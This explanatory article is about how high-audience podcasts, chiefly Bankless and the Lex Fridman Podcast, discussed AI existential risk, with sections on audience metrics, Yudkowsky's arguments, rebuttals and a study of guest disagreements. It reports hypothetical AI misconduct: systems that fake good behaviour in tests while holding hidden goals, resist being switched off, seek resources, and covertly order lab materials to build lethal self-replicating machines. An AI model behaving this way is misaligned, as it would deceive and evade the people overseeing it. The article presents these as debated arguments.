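# AI risk on high-audience interview podcasts

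## Which podcasts are these, how large are their audiences, and what is the danger under discussion?

A long interview podcast is a conversation of one to four hours between a regular host and a guest, which the host publishes with little editing. Since early 2023, several of the largest have spent hours at a time on AI existential risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Before then, the subject was discussed mostly by researchers, philosophers and people on online forums. Podcast guests who have discussed it include heads of AI companies, researchers who quit those companies, campaigners who want AI development to stop, and scientists who think the fear is misplaced.

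These interviews are long even for podcasts. A three-hour conversation is more than four times the length of the average episode, which Barrett Media puts at roughly 41 minutes. The extra time allows guests to make arguments with several steps. Much depends on the host, because no editor cuts or corrects weak answers before they reach the audience. Many people see or hear only a clip, an excerpt of a few seconds to a few minutes that the show or someone else publishes separately.

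Most of the money for these podcasts comes from advertisers. Hosts often read the advertisements themselves, and some shows also sell subscriptions that remove the advertisements or unlock extra material. Platforms also pay the biggest hosts. Spotify's 2024 contract with Joe Rogan combined a guaranteed minimum with a share of advertising sales, and the Wall Street Journal estimated that it was worth up to $250 million (The Sunday Post, *Controversial podcast host Joe Rogan signs new multi-year deal with Spotify*). Spotify renewed the deal in October 2026 without disclosing a price, but the Journal reported that the terms are similar (Reuters, *Spotify renews multiyear deal with podcaster Joe Rogan*, 2026). A host who gets a share of advertising sales earns more from a larger audience, regardless of what listeners take away from the conversation.

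### The shows

*The Joe Rogan Experience* is the largest of them. Rogan, a comedian and martial-arts commentator, started it in 2009 and talks to comedians, fighters, scientists, businesspeople and politicians, often for three hours. Podcast directories list it as comedy. Its listeners are a broad group but lean young and male, and AI is a small part of why they listen.

Steven Bartlett, a British entrepreneur, hosts *The Diary of a CEO*, which began with business and now also covers health, psychology and relationships. Its listeners tend to want advice on work and life. The show entered the top twenty in the United States for the first time in the second quarter of 2026, when Bartlett's guests included JD Vance and Ivanka Trump, according to Podcasting Today's *Edison Podcast Metrics reveals US top podcasts Q2 2026* (2026).

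Lex Fridman, a research scientist at MIT, launched the *Lex Fridman Podcast* in 2018 as a show about AI. He now also interviews presidents and athletes, but his core audience is still interested in science and engineering. The *Dwarkesh Podcast* is narrower. Its host, Dwarkesh Patel, reads a guest's technical work beforehand and asks about the details, and many of his listeners build AI systems or invest in them. *Bankless*, hosted by Ryan Sean Adams and David Hoffman, covers cryptocurrency for people who trade it or write software for it. It is relevant here because of a February 2023 interview with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been warning of AI catastrophe for about two decades.

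### How many people listen

*U.S. Podcast and Online Audio Consumption Reach Record Highs* (Edison Research, 2026) estimates that 58% of Americans aged 12 and over, or 167 million people, consume a podcast in a given month, and 45%, or 130 million, in a given week. The estimates come from a January 2026 survey of 2,050 people. The weekly number was 115 million a year earlier, according to *Edison: Every Podcast Frequency Measure Hits Record* (Radio Ink, 2026). Monthly use is highest among people aged 35 to 54, at 68%, and lowest among those 55 and over, at 44%. Podcasts also overtook talk radio in 2025, with 40% of Americans' spoken-word listening time to talk radio's 39%, according to Edison data reported in *Study shows Americans now listen to podcasts more than talk radio* (Pew Research Center, 2026).

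The public evidence on individual shows consists mostly of rankings. Edison ranks shows by reach, meaning the number of people in a show's audience. It estimates reach from interviews, and for one quarter of 2025 it questioned 5,000 weekly podcast consumers, according to PPC Land's *Top 50 US podcasts for Q3 2025 released by Edison Research* (2025). In the third quarter of 2026 Rogan came first in the United States and *The Diary of a CEO* came sixteenth, up from twentieth. (These positions come from a Podnews press release with the wrong quarter in its title, *The Top 50 Podcasts in the US for Q4 2025* (2026).) Podnews' *The Top 25 Podcasts in the UK for Q3 2026* (2026) lists the same two shows first and second in Britain. They also came first and second worldwide on Spotify in 2026. *The Diary of a CEO* was sixth on Spotify's American list, according to Stern's *Spotify Wrapped 2026 Results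 Revealed* (2026). Fridman, Patel and *Bankless* do not appear in Spotify's top ten, worldwide or American, or in Edison's American top twenty, so any influence they have had on the AI debate did not come from having an audience as large as Rogan's.

Other charts rank different shows first. On Apple's American chart for 2026, Rogan fell from first to third, behind the true-crime show *Crime Junkie* and the *New York Times*' *The Daily*, as Stern reported in *Joe Rogan Dethroned as Apple Podcasts Reveals Most Popular Podcasts of 2026* (2026). The measurement firm Podtrac also ranked *Crime Junkie* first in September 2026, but it covers only participating networks, according to Talkers' *Crime Junkie Stays Atop Podtrac's September 2026 Top Podcasts Chart* (2026). Weekly podcast consumers in the United States name YouTube as their main podcast platform more often than any other; 17% name Spotify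 and 9% Apple, as Talkers reported in *Edison: YouTube Dominates as #1 Podcast Platform* (2026). An Apple chart therefore misses most of the audience of a show that people mainly watch.

### Why the numbers do not compare

Rogan has more than 18 million followers on Spotify and more than 21 million on YouTube, according to Reuters. Adding the two would count people who follow the show in both places twice. Neither figure measures the audience of an episode, because a follower need not play anything. *Spotify renews Joe Rogan on multi-year license, price undisclosed* (Rijo, 2026) makes this last point about the Spotify figure, which the company published without a count of plays.

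Under the guidelines of the Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB), a trade body, a download counts once a device should have received enough of the file to play for one minute, whether or not anyone plays it. Repeat downloads within 24 hours do not add to the total. In *How to understand podcast stats*, Cridland estimates that about 13% of downloads go unheard. The estimate relies on a bug in mid-2021 that stopped some versions of Apple's app from fetching episodes automatically. Downloads to Apple's app fell by 31% while listening held steady. Apple accounted for about 40% of all downloads, which gives a figure close to 13% for podcasting as a whole. Cridland concedes that this is a rough number from one summer.

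A play or a view requires somebody to start the episode, but each company sets its own threshold. Since June 2026 Spotify has counted a play after 30 seconds. According to Podnews' *Spotify redefines a “play”*, Apple counts anything above zero seconds. This apparently includes each tap of the play button after a pause, as one show had 2,093 downloads to Apple's app in May 2026 but 3,200 Apple "plays". YouTube has never published its definition of a view, but people in the industry generally believe it is also 30 seconds, according to Podnews' *A new AMP member*.

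Unlike plays, views and downloads, watch time (views multiplied by average viewing time) measures how much of the conversation people heard. For example, imagine two audiences of 1,000 people for a three-hour interview. Each person in the first hears all of it on Spotify, half in the morning and half in the afternoon. Each person in the second opens it on YouTube and leaves after two minutes. Spotify counts 2,000 plays and YouTube counts 1,000 views, assuming the belief about its 30-second threshold is right, so the ratio is two to one. But the first audience listened for 3,000 hours and the second watched for about 33, a ratio of ninety to one. If the first audience had used an ordinary podcast app, the IAB rules would have produced 1,000 downloads, the same number as the second audience's YouTube views.

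The industry is trying to agree on one unit. In *Announcing The AMP Accords* (2026), the Alliance for Measurement in Podcasting proposed that all platforms count a play after at least 30 seconds. This would make comparisons easier for advertisers, but it would help very little in judging whether an audience followed an argument, since 30 seconds is 1/360 of a three-hour interview. Rankings also describe whole shows, so Rogan's first place is no evidence of how many people heard any particular episode about AI.

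### The argument for danger, and the replies

The argument centers on the frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their stated aim is often artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Guests who fear catastrophe emphasize different points, but most rely on something like the following steps.

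1. Labs train their systems and do not design them by hand. A training program adjusts billions of numbers inside a network until its output scores well, and no engineer writes down what the finished system will aim at.
2. Nobody can reliably verify the goals that result. A system may do well in tests because it has the intended goal, or because good behavior in tests serves some other one, and from outside the two can look identical.
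3. Competition rewards speed. A lab that stops to check gives ground to rivals, and governments face the same pressure from other governments.
4. If progress continues, some lab will build superintelligence.
5. So people may end up sharing the world with a system that is far more capable than they are, has goals that nobody chose, and will not let them correct it.

"Goal" here means the outcomes that a system's behavior tends to bring about, whether or not the system has feelings or wishes. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. Steps 1 and 2 therefore amount to the claim that alignment is unsolved, and step 3 to the claim that labs will go ahead anyway.

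The first three steps describe a familiar problem, in which companies release an unreliable product too early. The argument reaches extinction only with step 4 and a premise that speakers often leave unsaid, which is that a system with the wrong goal would tend to act against people. The usual support for this premise is that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without being switched off, so a capable enough system would seek resources and resist being switched off whatever its final aim.

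Some skeptics reject step 4. They think current methods produce systems that imitate patterns in their training data and will level off before reaching general competence. The pace of progress since 2023 has weakened this objection more than any other. Others accept that AI could become generally competent but see no reason why it would be driven to dominate. They argue that humans compete for power because they evolved to, whereas machines have no such evolutionary history. Those who fear catastrophe reply that a system needs only a goal and skill in pursuing it, not an instinct, for their premise about resources to hold.

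Engineers often dispute step 2. They argue that aircraft became safe through testing, failure and repair, without anyone proving in advance that they could not crash, and that small AI failures should likewise give warning of larger ones. The strength of this argument depends on the speed of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A slow takeoff would give engineers years to learn from mistakes, but a fast one might leave no time to repair the first serious failure.

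Some critics also object that talk of extinction draws attention from harms AI already causes, such as fraud and biased decisions, and flatters the labs by making their products sound all-powerful. They may well be right about priorities and publicity, but their objection has no bearing on whether the five steps hold.

Podcast guests often summarize their view of the danger as a p(doom), the probability they give to AI leading to extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Guests with very different views can give the same figure. One may say 10% because superintelligence seems unlikely but would almost certainly be fatal, and another because it seems almost certain but would probably stay under control. Hosts also ask for timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will reach a given level such as AGI. "Doomer" is an often pejorative name for someone who thinks AI catastrophe is likely.

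### Why early 2023

Listeners had already heard warnings in September 2018, when Elon Musk told Rogan that his years of trying to persuade people to slow down and regulate AI had been futile. Newspapers covered the interview mainly because Musk smoked marijuana on camera. At that time, a guest had to ask the audience to imagine a machine that could hold a conversation. OpenAI released its chatbot, ChatGPT, on November 30, 2022, and within about two months it had an estimated 100 million users, many of whom had never used anything like it.

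AI users and podcast audiences now overlap heavily. Edison Research found that by January 2026, 57% of Americans aged 12 and over had used a generative AI assistant, a level podcasts took 16 years to reach. More than half of those users listen to or watch podcasts every week, compared with roughly a third of non-users. This shared audience was only beginning to form in February 2023, and the *Bankless* hosts invited Yudkowsky less than three months after ChatGPT appeared.

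## What happened on the Bankless episode of February 2023, and what followed it?

The hosts of *Bankless* wanted an episode on AI that would end with a discussion of cryptocurrency. On February 20, 2023, they published *We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, an interview of more than an hour and a half. They wrote in the show notes (Bankless, 2023) that it had sent them into an existential crisis.

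Yudkowsky's work had some connection to the show's usual subjects. Bankless often discusses coordination failures, in which people who each act sensibly leave the group worse off, and a race to build AI is an obvious example. Cryptocurrency owners, including Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin, had also donated to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit where Yudkowsky works on alignment. According to *Full Transcript*, a lightly edited text posted on the forum LessWrong, he had time for podcasts because he was on sabbatical, burned out after 20 years of working on alignment.

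Ryan Sean Adams, who asked most of the questions, had read a lot of Yudkowsky's writing and heard him on Sam Harris's podcast in 2018, but he had not expected Yudkowsky to have so little hope. He introduced Yudkowsky as someone working to stop AI from killing everyone, or at least from banning cryptocurrency.

### How the conversation turned

Early in the episode, Yudkowsky rated the danger from ChatGPT itself at zero because it was not smart enough to do much harm. He hoped the technology would stall for ten years but did not expect it to, and it has not. Adams then asked how people would experience a superintelligence. When Yudkowsky replied that they mostly would not, because they would be dead, Adams said "What?" and laughed.

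Yudkowsky then described how AI might kill everyone. An AI in some lab becomes able to write a better AI, and the process accelerates. The resulting system keeps quiet, emails instructions to a company that makes DNA and proteins to order, and pays somebody to mix what arrives in the mail. The mixture yields microscopic machines that copy themselves using air and sunlight, and a couple of days later everyone on Earth dies in the same second.

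This was about half an hour in, and the hosts spent much of the remaining time looking for ways to avoid the outcome Yudkowsky described. Adams asked whether good AIs could fight the bad ones, whether everyone building AI could agree to be careful, and whether an AI might ignore people as people mostly ignore ants. Yudkowsky gave him no reassurance on any of these. Late in the interview, Adams dropped the cryptocurrency questions, including one about whether AIs might someday turn programmable money against people. He compared himself and his co-host, David Hoffman, to patients with a terminal diagnosis and asked how long they had. Yudkowsky said it could be three years or fifteen, and that he did not expect it to take fifty unless some other catastrophe came first. Hoffman said crypto was apparently not as risky as AI after Adams read the show's standard warning about crypto's risks.

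Adams recorded an introduction afterwards, telling listeners to skip the episode if they were not ready for an existential crisis. He said he wanted to refute Yudkowsky but did not know enough to disagree. This lack of knowledge is the interview's main weakness as a source of information, because listeners heard the other side only in Yudkowsky's own unflattering summary, although he said plainly that his view was not the consensus.

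### The argument Yudkowsky gave

Yudkowsky began by explaining what it means for a machine to be smarter than people. A share price can be wrong, but an ordinary investor cannot tell in which direction, so the market is "efficient" relative to that investor. Likewise, a person who overrules a top chess engine will do worse. He thinks a superintelligence would be efficient in this sense relative to all of humanity, on every task. Nobody could predict its particular moves, because that would take equal skill. But people could predict that it would achieve its goal, just as they can predict that a chess engine will beat them without knowing which moves it will play. The outcome would therefore depend on what the system was trying to bring about.

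Yudkowsky argued from evolution that developers cannot control this. Natural selection optimized human ancestors only for spreading their genes, but they had no idea what genes were. They had drives, such as those for sex and rich food, that happened to lead to reproduction in the environment of the time. In the modern environment, the same drives lead people to use contraception and eat ice cream. Training an AI also selects for outward results, so he expects it to produce a jumble of drives that diverge from the makers' intentions once the system meets situations unlike its training. He argued that such a system would not have to hate people to kill them, because if it did not care about them, it would have some other use for their atoms.

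In his view, the difficulty has little to do with the subtleties of ethics. He gave the example of asking an AI to copy a strawberry, cell for cell, without destroying the world. Only a powerful system could do this, because it would have to invent new technology, and he said nobody knows how to give such a system even that goal safely.

Yudkowsky's bleakest claim was that the first attempt to align a superintelligence must succeed, because one with the wrong goals would kill everyone who might have learned from the mistake. He said that people could solve alignment if they had 50 years and unlimited free retries. New fields of science usually start out too optimistic, and researchers learn from failure why the problem is hard. AI itself took about 70 years to do things its founders hoped to make substantial progress on in one summer.

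This conclusion also assumes that lessons from weaker systems, on which researchers can retry as often as they like, will not carry over to a superintelligence. Yudkowsky thinks that they mostly will not, because powerful systems will run into problems that weak ones never meet. He also expects little time for practice, and pointed out that Go programs went from competing with professionals to challenging the world champion in about a year. He predicted that superintelligence would kill everyone before lesser AIs had killed a million people. In a later question session, though, he allowed that getting today's models to do what people want is "at the very core, a similar problem." Much of his dispute with better-informed critics is over how similar the two problems are.

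He did not expect a political solution either, and said that anyone hoping for one had not understood the technical problem. He asked the hosts to imagine a bomb that anyone could make from laundry detergent. It would produce gold as it grew, until it reached a size that nobody could calculate in advance and ignited the atmosphere. To prevent this, every country would have to give up the gold without proof of the danger.

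### The debrief, the collectible and the listeners' questions

The hosts record a conversation about each episode, normally for paying members only, but they released this one to everybody on February 21. In the notes to the 31-minute recording, Bankless' *DEBRIEF* (2023), they explained that the fate of humanity might depend on it. Adams later said that they had wondered why an AI would not simply leave Earth and let people be.

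They also turned the interview into a set of 100 collectible digital tokens on the Ethereum blockchain. Bankless (2023) promised 10% of the proceeds to MIRI in its listing on the marketplace OpenSea. The artwork came from a passage in which Yudkowsky says that the first very powerful AI will be "evil." He had picked up the word from Adams's question about good and evil AIs. It summarizes his view poorly, since he had already explained that the AI would be indifferent.

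Before the end of February, Yudkowsky returned for a live session on Twitter, where the hosts asked him listeners' questions. Several were sharper than those in the interview. One listener objected that an AI on the internet would still depend on people to do physical work. Yudkowsky answered that it would use them only until it had built something faster. Hoffman replied that this relied on technology that does not exist, and Yudkowsky said that a smarter mind would invent it. His argument does not depend on the microscopic machines, but it does require some way for an AI on the internet to gain physical power, and the one he described is speculative.

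When Adams relayed a listener's doubt that an AI would have to kill anyone, Yudkowsky conceded that a system would spare people if it cared about them even very slightly. But he thought that building a system that cared slightly would be just as hard as building one that cared fully, just as a computer that runs Windows 11 only occasionally still needs all the Windows code. The comparison works only if concern for people is a single complicated thing that somebody has to write from scratch. Other listeners suggested that AIs might absorb it from the human writing they train on. Yudkowsky called this a distant glimmer of hope. He said a system that predicts people must contain some knowledge of what they value, but nobody knew how to make that knowledge control its plans.

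LessWrong posted a transcript of the interview within about a week. Its editors wrote that they did so because the podcast had gotten a lot of traction, but they gave no audience figures.

### Hanson and Christiano answer on the same show

Adams had asked Yudkowsky whom to consult for a second opinion. Yudkowsky said the main technical opponent was Paul Christiano, a researcher he credits with inventing the key training method behind ChatGPT. He also suggested Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University with whom he had debated the future of AI more than a decade earlier. The show interviewed both men in April.

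Hanson's interview came first, on April 15. Bankless' *We're Not Going to Die* (2023) presents it as a sequel and lists his main claims. He thinks that a civil war among many AIs is more likely than domination by one, and that regulation of AI is a greater threat than AI itself. If many systems have similar power, no single one can carry out Yudkowsky's sudden takeover. That is a real objection to the scenario, but it is weaker evidence that people would be safe, since rival AIs that are all indifferent to humans could harm them while competing with each other. Bankless titled the episode *Eliezer is Wrong. We’re NOT Going to Die with Robin Hanson* in podcast feeds, contradicting the title of Yudkowsky's episode from eight weeks earlier.

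Christiano followed a week later. He had led the language model alignment team at OpenAI and then ran the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. The hosts asked him how big, how hard and how solvable the problem is, according to Bankless' *How to Solve AI Alignment with Paul Christiano* (2023). When Bankless sold this episode as a collectible too, it described the hosts as on a mission to calm their fears. But the quotation it chose for the artwork was about how people might die. Christiano thought this was more likely to happen after people had deployed AI everywhere, and the systems together could kill everyone if they ever tried to, than in an attack out of the blue.

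Christiano therefore shares Yudkowsky's fear but disagrees about how AI would lead to disaster. If AI spreads through the economy first, as in a slow takeoff, engineers get at least some of the retries that Yudkowsky thinks they will not have.

By then the hosts had taken up AI risk as a cause. In an April article, Bankless told readers that crypto had no future unless humanity survived, and urged them to spread the word about alignment.

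### Quintin Pope's rebuttal

The most thorough written reply came in March 2023 from Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of doom at about 5%. His *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023) goes through the interview claim by claim.

Pope thinks the evolution analogy is close to worthless. Evolution shapes genes, which set up how a brain learns, but each person then acquires most of their values during life. AI training directly adjusts the network that stores the learned values. On this view, ancient and modern humans are separate learners who grew up in different surroundings. Modern people like ice cream because they ate it and found it rewarding, so their taste for it is not an example of a trained system going astray in a new setting. Pope concludes that developers should avoid rewarding AIs for bad actions.

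One commenter on LessWrong replied that this just tells developers to use the right reward, which they do not know how to specify. Pope had already admitted it would not be easy, because the reward often comes from another trained model, and its makers do not know exactly how that model works. His point about evolution removes a reason to think training must fail, but it does not show that training will work.

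Pope bases his positive case on training data. Current methods can produce only a small part of the possibly enormous space of minds, and they do so mostly from human writing. That writing is full of people acting on human values, but nobody has ever copied a strawberry cell by cell. Pope therefore expects broadly decent behavior to be easier to instill than Yudkowsky's single odd goal. The same commenter answered that the strawberry stands for any task that requires new science, for which there are few human examples to learn from.

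They also disagree about whether alignment resembles computer security. Yudkowsky wants researchers to think like security engineers, who assume that an attacker will find every flaw. Pope objects that the training process is not an attacker. A defense that stops 99% of hackers will soon stop almost none, because hackers adapt, but a training method that produces good values 99% of the time does not get worse with use. He suggests dealing with the remaining failures by training several systems and having them check one another. Pope accepts that a badly misaligned AI would become an adversary, and says the aim should be never to create one. The security analogy is thus weaker for training than Yudkowsky implied, though it applies in full if training fails.

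Pope argues that Go is a misleading example of how fast AI progresses. Skill at a single task often jumps, while competence across many tasks rises more smoothly. Go also has exact rules for who wins, so a program can practice without human help, which is much harder to arrange for scientific research.

Another of Pope's objections rested on a misunderstanding. Yudkowsky had told the hosts that current AIs, unlike people, do not get smarter as they run, and Pope took this to mean that they do not improve during training. In the comments, Yudkowsky called the post "kinda long" and asked for its strongest part, and Pope picked this objection. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant only that GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, does not learn while answering. Pope added the correction to his post and argued that Yudkowsky's point still failed, because developers already knew how to make models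 learn continuously and had seen no great leap in ability from it.

Yudkowsky was also surprised that anyone would choose to rebut an unrehearsed podcast for a lay audience when his written arguments were available. Pope answered that he had already responded to the written version of the evolution argument in a post seven months earlier. Over those seven months, that post had drawn less than 5% of the comments that his reply to the podcast got in a day.

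### Did the episode launch Yudkowsky's media career?

In late March 2023, the month after the Bankless episode, Yudkowsky called in a *Time* essay for an international halt to large AI training runs. His interviews with Lex Fridman and Dwarkesh Patel came out within about a week of the essay, and he appeared on Ezra Klein's podcast in 2025.

But other events explain much of this. OpenAI released GPT-4 in mid-March, and two weeks later an open letter called for a six-month pause in training more powerful models. Yudkowsky wrote the *Time* essay because he thought the letter did not go far enough. He told Patel that friends had persuaded him not to assume the idea was hopeless outside the tech industry. His sabbatical had also left him free to accept invitations before *Bankless* published the episode. The episode may have shown other hosts that he was willing to talk and that people would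 listen, but the order of events does not prove it. The question session, Hanson's interview and Pope's rebuttal are clearer effects, because each responded explicitly to the episode.

The essay also departed from what Yudkowsky had told the *Bankless* audience weeks earlier, that any hope lay in a technical solution. He had called the interview an experiment and said he mostly expected it to do more harm than good, by encouraging people to bring him clever ideas that he had rejected 20 years before.

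He later made the case at greater length in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book written with his MIRI colleague Nate Soares. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) repeat the complaint about analogies, arguing that the book offers vague theory and long parables where readers would expect evidence. They are not neutral, since, as they acknowledge, critics say their own work endangers the world.

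## How does Lex Fridman interview lab leaders, safety researchers and skeptics?

Less than six weeks after the *Bankless* episode, Yudkowsky talked with Lex Fridman for more than three hours. Fridman was much better placed to argue with him. Unlike Adams, Fridman is an AI researcher, and he had already interviewed people who think Yudkowsky is wrong. But he seldom uses that knowledge to contradict a guest.

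Fridman asks broad questions, and the answers often run for several minutes. He tends to attribute his objections to someone else ("Somebody might argue") or turn them into questions. He often restates an answer in terms the guest is happy to accept. He also asks guests to "steelman" their opponents, which means giving the strongest version of a view they reject. He eventually turns to consciousness, death or the meaning of life.

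### Altman, then Yudkowsky

In March 2023, a few days before interviewing Yudkowsky, Fridman asked Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, to present the strongest version of Yudkowsky's case. Altman granted some chance that there is no hope. The only remedy he knew was to keep releasing and correcting systems, so that developers face fewer situations in which they have one chance to get it right, according to notes posted on LessWrong as *Sam Altman on GPT-4, ChatGPT, and the Future of AI*. His remedy depends on developers being able to avoid such situations, which Yudkowsky denies they can do.

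Fridman asked Yudkowsky whether weaker AIs could help people solve alignment. Yudkowsky doubted it because developers train these systems to produce answers that people approve of, and people cannot tell a good alignment proposal from a bad one. His point does not apply to questions with checkable answers. Anyone can confirm by multiplying that the cube root of 148,877 is 53, so only the correct answer will win approval. A plan for controlling a superintelligence is much harder to check before somebody relies on it. The objection therefore depends on the claim that alignment research cannot be broken into steps that people can verify.

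Fridman also drew a concession from Yudkowsky about the pace of progress. He asked whether a system might suddenly become unmistakably intelligent. Yudkowsky said he had expected something like that, with further discoveries along the way. Instead, he said, OpenAI had probably used much the same design as GPT-3, its earlier model, with about 20 times as much computing power, and GPT-4 had reached the threshold of general intelligence. That looked more like the slow takeoff on which Altman's plan depends.

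In the most awkward part of the interview, Yudkowsky asked Fridman to imagine himself in a box, thinking far faster than the slow-witted aliens who had built it, so that he would see people as a superintelligence might. Fridman kept changing the subject, and Yudkowsky had to keep bringing him back. Some listeners complained that Fridman did this whenever Yudkowsky was close to making his point. One suggested that Yudkowsky should have dropped the thought experiment once it failed.

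Fridman later disagreed, suggesting that the text AIs learn from might contain something deeply human. Yudkowsky answered that an alien could learn from the same text what people are like inside without becoming human. Training rewards a system for predicting human words, and a good predictor can resemble an actress playing a part. The exchange is similar to Yudkowsky's dispute with Quintin Pope, but Fridman relied mostly on intuition, while Pope could point to how training works.

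Other listeners noticed that neither Yudkowsky nor Fridman properly explained the premise about AI seeking resources and resisting being switched off. Both men were equally at fault, and many of Fridman's listeners were probably hearing the argument for the first time.

Lex Fridman and Eliezer Yudkowsky had time to explain AI risk in Lex Fridman Podcast's *#368*. The chapter list on the episode's page gives about 95 minutes to alignment and how AI might kill people, another 16 to consciousness and aliens, and the last 18 or so to ego, advice for young people, mortality and love. A reader commenting on *Why Eliezer should agree to a follow-up interview with Lex* thought the two men had struggled to understand each other and should try again.

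### LeCun on why the fear is misplaced

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then chief AI scientist at Meta, made his third appearance on the podcast in March 2024. Fridman asked him to explain what "AI doomers" believe and why they are wrong. LeCun answered that their scenarios rest on several false assumptions (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*).

LeCun told Fridman that he expects superintelligence to arrive gradually rather than as an event. He thinks developers will build something about as smart as a cat or a parrot, then improve it, adding safeguards at each stage. He expects many groups to do this at once, so if one system goes rogue, people can use well-behaved ones against it. He also rejects the idea that an intelligent system would want to take over. The desire to dominate belongs to social species such as humans, baboons and wolves, he said, while orangutans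 are almost as smart as people and lack it. He argued that developers would have to build that desire in, and that they have every incentive to build obedient systems instead.

Like other engineers who expect AI to become safe through testing and repair, LeCun pointed to aviation. He said manufacturers have no separate department for jet-engine safety because a better engine is also a safer one. He admitted that safeguards would sometimes fail in unexpected ways and that nobody would have a mathematical proof of safety, but he called it ridiculous to think that getting things slightly wrong would kill everyone.

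Fridman pressed hardest on persuasion. He described an AI that could convince anyone of anything and asked whether a government might use it as a weapon comparable to a nuclear bomb. LeCun said no, because by then everybody would deal with the digital world through a personal AI assistant at least as smart as the attacker's system, and it would discard propaganda like a spam filter. Fridman replied that it had mattered a great deal who got nuclear weapons first. LeCun said that AI breakthroughs spread too quickly for anyone to keep a lead, and that other groups had reproduced AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, within three months.

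This was a real challenge, and it drew a more specific argument from LeCun than he had given at first. But his answer works only if everyone has a capable assistant and those assistants are trustworthy, and their trustworthiness is the point in dispute. Fridman did not question this and moved on to LeCun's joke about people demanding a ban on ballpoint pens. He asked what "deep insights" LeCun had into the psychology of such fears, and a few minutes later told him, "Never stop, Yann. We love it."

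LeCun agreed that large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, are not controllable. He based his optimism on a different design that would pursue explicit objectives with safeguards written into them. Fridman responded with a joke, apparently about Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, and a general question about unintended consequences. LeCun's statements called for a follow-up about what would happen if language models became dangerous before the safer design was ready, but Fridman did not ask it. LeCun could have answered that language models cannot really reason or plan, as he had said earlier, but their progress since 2024 has made that answer much weaker.

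LeCun also mentioned the worry that AIs might eliminate people out of indifference. He called this preposterous, but his reasons addressed only the desire to dominate, which Yudkowsky's argument does not require. Fridman had interviewed Yudkowsky for three hours a year earlier and could have raised this objection, but he summarized LeCun's position back to him instead.

LeCun most feared that a few companies would control the AI systems people get their information from. He therefore wants developers to publish their models for anyone to use and change, and thinks keeping them private for security would be a serious mistake. According to *On the importance of Open Source AI* (2026), he still held these views that year, when he told the UN's Open Source Week that fears about AI are overblown.

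### What the guests disagree about

Fridman has asked hundreds of people similar questions, so researchers can compare their answers. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) does so for the first 493 episodes, which ran from April 2018 to March 2026, leaving out two that were unavailable. The study first came out in December 2025 and was revised the following September.

The researchers had two language models separately summarize what each guest said about AI's risks and effects, and a third compare the summaries and write a final version. They used the same arrangement to split each guest's reasoning into conclusions and premises. They sorted the premises into five kinds: current or past facts, forecasts, claims about causes, definitions and value judgments. Where an argument had a gap, the models added the premise the speaker seemed to be assuming. About three-quarters of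 the 1,943 conclusions needed at least one such addition.

The researchers then chose three topics: existential risk, jobs, and human relationships. For each, they paired every optimistic argument with every pessimistic one by a different speaker. They used the models to check whether one person could consistently hold both conclusions. If not, they had the models identify the incompatible claims behind those conclusions and mark some as "root" disagreements, which would remain even if the speakers settled the others.

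On existential risk, guests reached 87 optimistic conclusions, 106 pessimistic ones and 16 neutral ones. In 82% of the resulting 9,182 pairs, the two conclusions directly contradicted each other, compared with 37% for jobs and 26% for relationships. The table compares how often guests used each kind of premise with how often it caused a root disagreement, averaged across pairs.

| Kind of claim | Existential risk: premises | Existential risk: root disagreements | Jobs: premises | Jobs: root disagreements |
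|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | 28.6% | 40.1% | 29.0% | 37.8% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% | 18.9% | 47.8% |
| Fact | 38.6% | 19.0% | 33.8% | 7.5% |
| Value | 16.6% | 11.1% | 15.8% | 6.7% |

The two columns for each topic differ because some kinds of premise are more contentious than others. Causes and forecasts account for about two-thirds of the root disagreements on existential risk, while guests argue over facts only half as often as their use of facts would predict. Koçak and colleagues conclude that the dispute is mainly about what AI will do and how it will behave, and that moral differences play a small part. Relationships may be an exception, since guests who discussed AI companions disagreed more about values and definitions, such as what counts as a genuine human connection, but this sample was too small for the difference to be statistically significant.

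One of their pairs sets LeCun against Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist whom Fridman interviewed later in 2024. LeCun concludes that people can manage the risks. One line of his argument has four premises:

- Forecast: people will have AI assistants at least as smart as any system that attacks them.
- Cause: those assistants will block the attacks.
- Fact: new technologies have always led to countermeasures.
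- Cause: breakthroughs spread quickly, so nobody gains a lasting advantage.

Yampolskiy concludes that permanent control of superintelligence is impossible, like a perpetual motion machine. In his view, it would require the most complex software ever written to run without a bug for a century or more. Nobody has done that with complex software, and this software would also keep rewriting itself. Testing can never provide complete certainty, and humanity could not try again after going extinct.

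The models found three root disagreements between them. The first is whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety work to keep up. The second is whether a world full of well-behaved AIs could contain a failure and recover from it. The third is whether the history of countermeasures is any guide to a harm that nobody survives. Four further disagreements depend on the first and would disappear with it if progress turned out to be slow, but Yampolskiy could still maintain that one unrecoverable failure would be enough.

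The dispute between Yampolskiy and LeCun seems to be partly about values, although the researchers say otherwise because both men regard extinction as unacceptable. Yampolskiy wants a permanent guarantee of safety, while LeCun told Fridman that no proof of safety would be possible and was content to proceed without one. People who agree that extinction would be terrible can still disagree about how much risk of it to accept in exchange for AI's benefits, and forecasts can't resolve that disagreement.

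The researchers anticipate the objection that speakers often leave their values unstated. They reply that their method recovers unstated premises, including 42.5% of value judgments. This depends on models correctly inferring what a speaker left out. The researchers also cite a project in which experts with opposing views debated AI risk for months. It too traced most of the disagreement to causes and forecasts.

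Two doctoral students checked the arguments that the models had extracted from 30 of the summaries and accepted 196 of 200 without reservation. An earlier version of the system had done worse, and the students found arguments that it had missed. The check did not test whether the summaries were faithful to the conversations or whether the models then compared the arguments correctly.

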